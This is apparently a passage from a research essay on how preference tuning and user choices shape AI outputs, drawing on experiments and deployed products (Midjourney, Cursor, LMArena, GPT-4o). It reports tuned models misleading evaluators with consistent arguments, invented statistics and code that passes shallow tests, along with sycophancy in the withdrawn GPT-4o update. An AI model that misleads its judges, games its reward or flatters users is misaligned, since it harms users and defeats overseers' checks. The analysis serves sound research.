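The answers themselves were barely more correct after tuning. If correctness had not changed at all, simple arithmetic would show where the extra approval came from. Let $\Delta A$ be the rise in approval and $\Delta E$ the rise in the error rate. Accepting another wrong answer raises both, while accepting another right answer raises approval and lowers the error rate. The approval that went to wrong answers is therefore

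$$\frac{\Delta A + \Delta E}{2}$$

and the approval that went to right answers is $(\Delta A - \Delta E)/2$. In programming, practically all of the 14.3 points went to wrong programs. With the Chatbot Arena reward, 8.4 of the 9.4 points went to wrong answers. With the reward from judged arguments, approval of wrong answers added 10.8 points and approval of right ones fell by 4.8. In the model where approval is quality plus error, this is a case where nearly all of the added approval is error.

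The evaluators' comments suggest how the tuned models misled them. The untuned reading model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, while the tuned one argued consistently and backed its claims with invented statistics. The tuned coding model's programs had fewer obvious bugs and were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

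The researchers also tuned the models with a reward based on the real answers. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less than before. So the harm came mainly from the choice of reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Current developers often train on programming tasks with full sets of tests, which is closer to this control than to the two-test reward.

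The results have some weak points. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take a typical reader around 15 minutes, but evaluators had only three, so they had to trust the argument or search for key phrases. Even before tuning, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, when random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The programming result comes from ten people. Nine did worse after tuning, but the $p$-value was 0.049, compared with 0.003 in the reading experiments. One could also object that rewarding programs for passing two easy tests will obviously produce programs that pass easy tests.

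Wen and colleagues have a fair answer to the last objection. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgments, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another and 0.49 for passing all the tests. The reward was thus nearly as good a stand-in for a typical evaluator, weaknesses included, as another evaluator would be. The Chatbot Arena reward, which wasn't built for the experiment, raised acceptance of wrong answers by about as much as the purpose-built one.

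People in this study judged single answers, and having several to choose from could help or hurt their judgment. It could help because two answers that contradict each other can't both be right. But a user only gets that warning if the answers differ, and tuned models often give similar ones. She may also choose by the same checks that training rewarded. For example, if she asks for four programs and they all pass the two or three simple tests she writes, those tests can't help her choose among them, even if the programs differ on harder cases.

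The higher acceptance rates would also compound over a set of answers. If two of four reading answers are wrong and she judges each one separately, her chance of catching both would fall from 35% to 12% at the rates for the reward from judged arguments.

The researchers tested whether a detector that reads a model's internal activations could help developers remove misleading answers before anyone sees them. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model in this study.

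### Choosing among ideas, with a better outcome measure

To test whether tuning makes live choice less useful, a researcher would offer people several outputs from generators with different amounts of tuning and measure something other than how much people liked what they chose. The closest experiments vary something other than the amount of tuning.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) used a model prompted as ten different personas to write 300 story plots. In the study, 100 people in the UK were then asked to write an eight-sentence story. One group had no AI help, one could ask for a single plot idea, and one could ask for up to five. The outcome was the story itself, which is a better measure than a click. Both assisted groups drew from the same varied pool, so comparing the groups can't show what happens when the ideas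 are nearly alike, as they would be from a model with ordinary prompts. Each group had 32 or 33 usable stories, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) examines variety in ideas for new products. It reports that ideas from AI brainstorming are slightly better on average and much more likely to be among the best, and that pooling ideas from several companies' models brings diversity almost back to the level of human ideas.

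That finding seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' result that replies from 21 models were hardly more useful than replies from one. The likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. Models from different companies may propose different products but still share an outlook on religion and family. A user choosing a product idea could then gain a lot from seeing replies from several companies' models, while a religious user looking for a condolence message would gain little.

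How people work with a model may matter as much as what it offers. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) studied people who first wrote an idea and then refined it with a model. It compared a mode in which the model led with two in which the person led, one using questions and the other using suggestions. Ideas became more alike in the model-led and suggestion modes but not in the question mode, as measured by how far each idea's embedding lay from the center of all the initial ideas. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it fits the view that people move toward whatever text a model shows them.

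Many people also let a model write the first version. In one experiment in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 83% of the 200 participants with access to AI used it for at least a first draft. They made about three requests each, about 60% of them for drafting and only 7% for editing. To help measure what people add, the researchers compared how similar participants' texts were to one another at the first AI draft and in the final submission. Researchers would need the same comparison for a product that offers four drafts, to learn whether choosing leads to more varied final texts or whether most users send something close to what they would have received without a choice.

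## Deployed products that learn from what users pick

Some companies collect far more user choices than any laboratory could. When users of their products pick, accept or vote for an output, that choice can both train the generator and decide which outputs people end up with. Because these companies were building products, not running experiments, their records leave out much of what a researcher would want to know.

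### Four pictures and an upscale button

Midjourney sells an image generator that answers each prompt with a grid of four images. In the version that the company's *Model Version 4* covers, buttons marked U1 to U4 under the grid give the user a larger copy of the image she selects. Users made many of these choices in public, on the company's server on the chat platform Discord. For *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023), researchers collected 693,528 prompts from one of the server's channels over about five weeks, along with the images, times and anonymized user identities.

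An upscale is a stronger signal of preference than a free click. *FakeInversion* (2024) used only upscaled Midjourney images, assuming that the images users had spent credits on were better. That is plausible, but nobody checked it, and a user may upscale an image because it is the least bad of the four offered.

*JourneyDB* (2023) is a large dataset gathered from the Midjourney server, and according to Ferbach and colleagues, it includes only the images that users chose to upscale. Other researchers have trained on it, including for *Diffusion-Sharpening* (2025), a method for fine-tuning image generators. Midjourney's users therefore helped select the training data for other generators, much as in the retraining loop that theorists study. Because the dataset leaves out the three rejected images, nobody training on it can tell whether a user picked from four very different pictures or four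 near-copies.

Midjourney refers to special rating sessions, not everyday upscales, when it explains how it tunes its models. In *V8 Rating Party!*, it asked users to pick the more beautiful of two images, or skip the pair if they weren't sure. It warned them that the images were "meant to be plain/boring/unopinionated and even bad" so that the system could learn what the community wants. Using plainer images is sensible because picks among polished, similar outputs reveal little.

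Midjourney also tried to keep one kind of shared error out of the ratings. In *Video rating party! Round 1*, it told people not to pick extremely broken videos, even if they found them funny.

Some picks train a profile of one person's taste instead of the shared model. According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, a user needs 40 ratings to start a profile, which should be fairly stable by 200. With such a profile, a generator can partly tailor its outputs to the user's taste, which it couldn't do without information about the user. The user's choice among those outputs can then focus on what is particular to the request.

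Gwern complains that most of Midjourney's comparisons are uninformative. A user who prefers a De Stijl painting to a photograph of a swimsuit model may dislike photographs, swimsuits or something else about the picture, so Gwern wants pairs that are as similar as possible. He is right that one pick gives information about only one combination of features. By the Fisher information formula, 40 picks can determine the effects of at most 40 separate features, unless the system also uses what it knows about other users. But a choice between identical images would give no information, and a few hundred picks between varied pairs can separate the effects of a moderate number of features.

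According to Midjourney's *Chaos / Variety*, the variety setting runs from 0 to 100 and defaults to 0. Higher values make the four images in a grid differ more but may make them follow the prompt less closely. Gwern (2025) suggests measuring a user's contribution by how many bits she supplies. Picking one image from a single grid supplies at most two bits, and picking one from eight grids, or 32 images, supplies at most five. The pick supplies less if the images are nearly alike, though her prompt may already have supplied far more.

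### Code suggestions trained on the Tab key

The code editor Cursor uses a model to predict a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing Tab. She sees only one suggestion, so she chooses between accepting it and writing the code herself. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, Jackson and Kravtsov, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on which suggestions programmers accept or reject. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

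Cursor gives the model a positive reward for an accepted suggestion, a negative one for a rejected suggestion and zero for showing nothing. Jain illustrates this with rewards of 0.75 and −0.25. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by staying silent unless $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further ones elsewhere in the code. In the simple version, the company has decided that an unwanted suggestion costs a third as much as a wanted one gains. A different cost would give a different threshold.

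To improve the model, Cursor uses the policy gradient theorem. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ (a particular suggestion, or none) when the code is in state $s$, and $R$ is the reward, the average reward $J$ rises fastest in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\right]$$

When a user accepts a suggestion, Cursor's model becomes more likely to make it again in that situation, and when a user rejects one, it becomes less likely to. Each training update averages over the current model's own actions, so data from an older version no longer fit. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users to collect new data, and releasing it and collecting enough for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor's model learns from both accepted and rejected suggestions, whereas the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analyse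 learns only from chosen outputs.

Jain reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher accept rate. If both are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since $0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$, but were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones. For example, if they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and dismiss 49 instead of 70. The model may have learned to hold back suggestions nobody wanted, to write better ones, or both.

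These figures measure acceptance. Jain doesn't report how much accepted code survived or worked, or describe how the company compared the two models. A model can raise its accept rate by suggesting only edits the programmer was obviously about to make. The size term in the real reward may limit this, but we don't know by how much.

A reject also may not mean that the programmer disliked the suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's loop that logs a reject if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If someone spent 12 seconds reading an unusual but good suggestion, the loop would log a reject and teach the model not to make that suggestion again.

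Users' choices can also select for approval even if accepted suggestions are never used in training. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for Copilot's edit suggestions. It tests each one offline and through internal use, then in online A/B experiments, where different users get different versions. Choosing a version by how users respond is another round of selection, and the winner's measured result will tend to overstate how good it is (the winner's curse). Suppose five equally good candidates reach the experiment and chance typically moves each measured accept rate by about 0.2 percentage points. On average, the one with the highest rate will look about 0.23 points better than it is.

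### Votes on a public leaderboard

The website LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and ranks models by the visitors' votes. Developers quote this ranking when they launch a model. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download. In the launch text, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Meta credited an "experimental chat version" of the model with a score of 1417 on LMArena.

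That version was not the one Meta had released. In a statement also preserved by Willison (2025), LMArena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version to its ranking and changed its policies. Meta had labelled the entry "experimental", and the rules had not specifically forbidden customized versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

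The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that Meta's experimental Llama 4 model, a customized version, wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons in the published comparisons. The newsletter AiNews reports that the public version then ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes Meta's explanation that it had optimized the experimental version "for conversationality".

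This is a rare case in which the same public judged two versions of one model, only one of which the developer had customized to win votes. It suggests that such tuning can raise approval considerably. It doesn't show that the extra approval was undeserved, because longer, friendlier answers may have served some voters better. Meta also hasn't published exactly how the two versions differed, so style may not account for the whole gap.

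A developer can tune for votes only if they are partly predictable. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, studied the preferences behind such votes. They started with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena and kept 18,319 that were in English, had a single exchange and didn't end in a tie. For each one, they gave GPT-4o the question, both answers and the voter's pick, and asked it for the most likely reasons. This produced 4,469 differently worded preferences, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the conversations.

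The 21 categories account for over 89% of the 4,469 preferences. The most common category was clarity, which GPT-4o gave as a reason in 48% of conversations, followed by thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%). Most conversations had two reasons.

No voter stated any of these reasons, although the abstract can give that impression. The researchers' claim that the categories cover over 90% of real human preferences comes from a separate check. They showed 50 online raters 20 comparisons each, told them which answer someone else had preferred, and asked why. The raters could tick any of five suggested reasons or "other reason(s)", and "other" came up 8.35% of the time. But some of the five suggestions were close to random, drawn from all the preferences in the dataset. A tick shows that the rater found something plausible on the list, which is weaker than showing that the 21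 categories cover everything people care about.

A short list of reasons also doesn't make votes predictable. If nearly everyone chooses a restaurant for its price, food or location, we still can't say where a given person will eat tonight. Thoroughness and conciseness are both on the list, and a more thorough answer is usually less concise. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the vote before it identified the reason. To test prediction, they would have had to hide the votes, score both answers on the 21 categories and check how often the scores predicted the winner.

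The study's best evidence for predictability comes from training. Vodrahalli and colleagues tuned two small models with DPO on the votes assigned to one category at a time, and found a significant improvement for nearly 40% of the categories. Tuning on the conciseness votes shortened answers by 60%. So a developer can often please voters on a particular point, at least when it is a matter of style.

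Rankings by reason also varied. GPT-4 came first overall but third for conciseness, where GPT-3.5 came first.

The researchers acknowledge that the voters were comparing models of very unequal ability. Strong and weak models are easy to tell apart by clarity and accuracy, but four drafts from one tuned generator would differ much less in both. Meta's reward model for Llama 2 did little better than chance on the closest pairs, so votes are probably harder to predict when users of such a product choose among similar drafts.

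### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users mostly saw one answer, which they could rate thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rather than choosing among drafts. But OpenAI said their approval was part of the training and a reason to release the update.

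OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, after supervised fine-tuning, the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a mix of reward signals that cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and so likely amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

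OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but "may have played a part" in the model's sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

A calculation shows how harmless-looking changes could combine in this way. Suppose the primary signal subtracts one point for flattery and the thumbs signal adds three. If thumbs have a share $s$ of the total reward, the net reward for flattery is $3s - (1-s) = 4s - 1$, which is negative until $s$ reaches 25%. Two changes that would each raise the share from zero to 15% would pass separate tests, but together they would raise it to 30% and make the net reward positive. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

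Before release, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. It judges such tests by thumbs feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The users seemed to like the new model, and the offline evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

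In OpenAI's account, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were both a new reward in training and one of the measures in the release test. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will learn to flatter and will also score better on a test that counts them. OpenAI explains the test's failure more broadly, saying its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail. It doesn't say how much the ratings counted in training or in the test. The case fits the pattern of an error shared by training and testing, but it doesn't prove that using the ratings in both was the cause.

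The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday. User feedback helped reveal the problem after release, though approval in the small test had helped hide it. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. People may like a flattering answer at first but tire of repeated flattery. That would fit OpenAI's remark in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first report on the episode, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

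OpenAI promised to block launches because of qualitative doubts even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also proposed letting more users try models and give feedback before deployment. That would help if users explained what bothered them, but more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would only measure the same approval more precisely.

### Logs that would separate the generator's share from the user's

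Outsiders can't check what Cursor, Midjourney and OpenAI chose to publish about their own products. Cursor compared its new model with the previous one, already a working product, rather than with an untuned model. Jain's account of Tab, Midjourney's posts about its rating sessions and OpenAI's reports on GPT-4o don't cover what happened to the outputs people approved. A company could fill most of these gaps by changing a small share of what it shows users and recording a little more.

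The basic design is the four-arm experiment again, with people instead of a reward model choosing among four drafts. The untuned generator should have had supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning. The developer assigns users to the four arms at random and measures quality by some later outcome. Under the earlier model with normally distributed quality and error, the results after best-of-64 training would be:

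| Generator | One draft | User picks from four | User's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Tuned, user shares the training signal's errors | 1.66 | 2.00 | 0.34 |
| Tuned, user's errors are independent | 1.66 | 2.15 | 0.49 |

The generator's share is the difference between the untuned and tuned rows under "One draft". A company that measures only what its users get from four tuned drafts has a single number under "User picks from four" and can't separate the generator's share from the users' share. It would need the other arms to learn whether the drafts were already good or the users chose well, and it would need the size of the users' share to learn whether they repeat the labelers' mistakes.

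Showing drafts in random order takes less effort, and it lets developers estimate how many picks reflect a choice between drafts. Suppose a product shows four drafts in random order, and some users click the first without reading the rest. If the first position gets 40% of picks instead of 25%, then about 20% of picks are of this kind, because $0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.40$. If the product instead puts the draft with the highest reward-model score first, these clicks look like agreement with the reward model, and training on them would reinforce whatever it already scores highly.

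A developer who doesn't want to give anyone four untuned drafts can include one with three tuned drafts in a small share of sets. If users pick the untuned draft 10% of the time and each tuned draft 30% of the time, the Luce rule puts the tuned drafts $\ln 3$, or 1.1 points, higher. But near-copies split the votes between them, so if users see the three tuned drafts as one option, the odds against the untuned draft are nine to one and the gap is 2.2 points. Showing one tuned and one untuned draft side by side avoids this ambiguity. Midjourney's rating sessions come closest to this among the published cases, but the company describes them as pairs of plain images, with no finished image for comparison.

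Midjourney could test variety in the same way, by raising the setting from 0 for a random 1% of prompts and comparing how often those users upscale an image, ask for four more or give up.

Cursor's loop also lacks data on the suggestions its model withholds, since there is no record of whether the programmer would have wanted them. If the model wrongly learns that nobody accepts a certain kind of edit, it stops offering that kind and gets no evidence that would correct the mistake. Some randomness in the model's behavior helps, and policy gradient methods need it anyway. The company could also show a small random sample of the suggestions the model would otherwise withhold and log the probability of showing each one, so that analysts can weight the rare cases correctly.

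Outcomes are easy to define for code, though they are hard to collect for condolence messages. An editor could record whether an accepted suggestion is still in the file a day later, or whether the tests pass. If 80% of accepted suggestions survive for a day and a developer wants to detect a one-percentage-point change, the usual rule of thumb is that each group needs about $16 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 / 0.01^2$, or 25,600, accepted suggestions. That is a tiny part of Cursor's daily traffic. Suggestions to the same person aren't independent, however, so the real number would be higher and the developer should randomize by person.

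The log also needs to keep the rejected drafts, any edits the user made and a pseudonymous ID that links each person's picks, so that analysts can tell stable taste from carelessness. At least one outcome measure has to stay out of training. Once a developer rewards the model for code that is still in place after a day, the model may learn to write code that programmers are slow to delete, and the measure is no longer an independent test.
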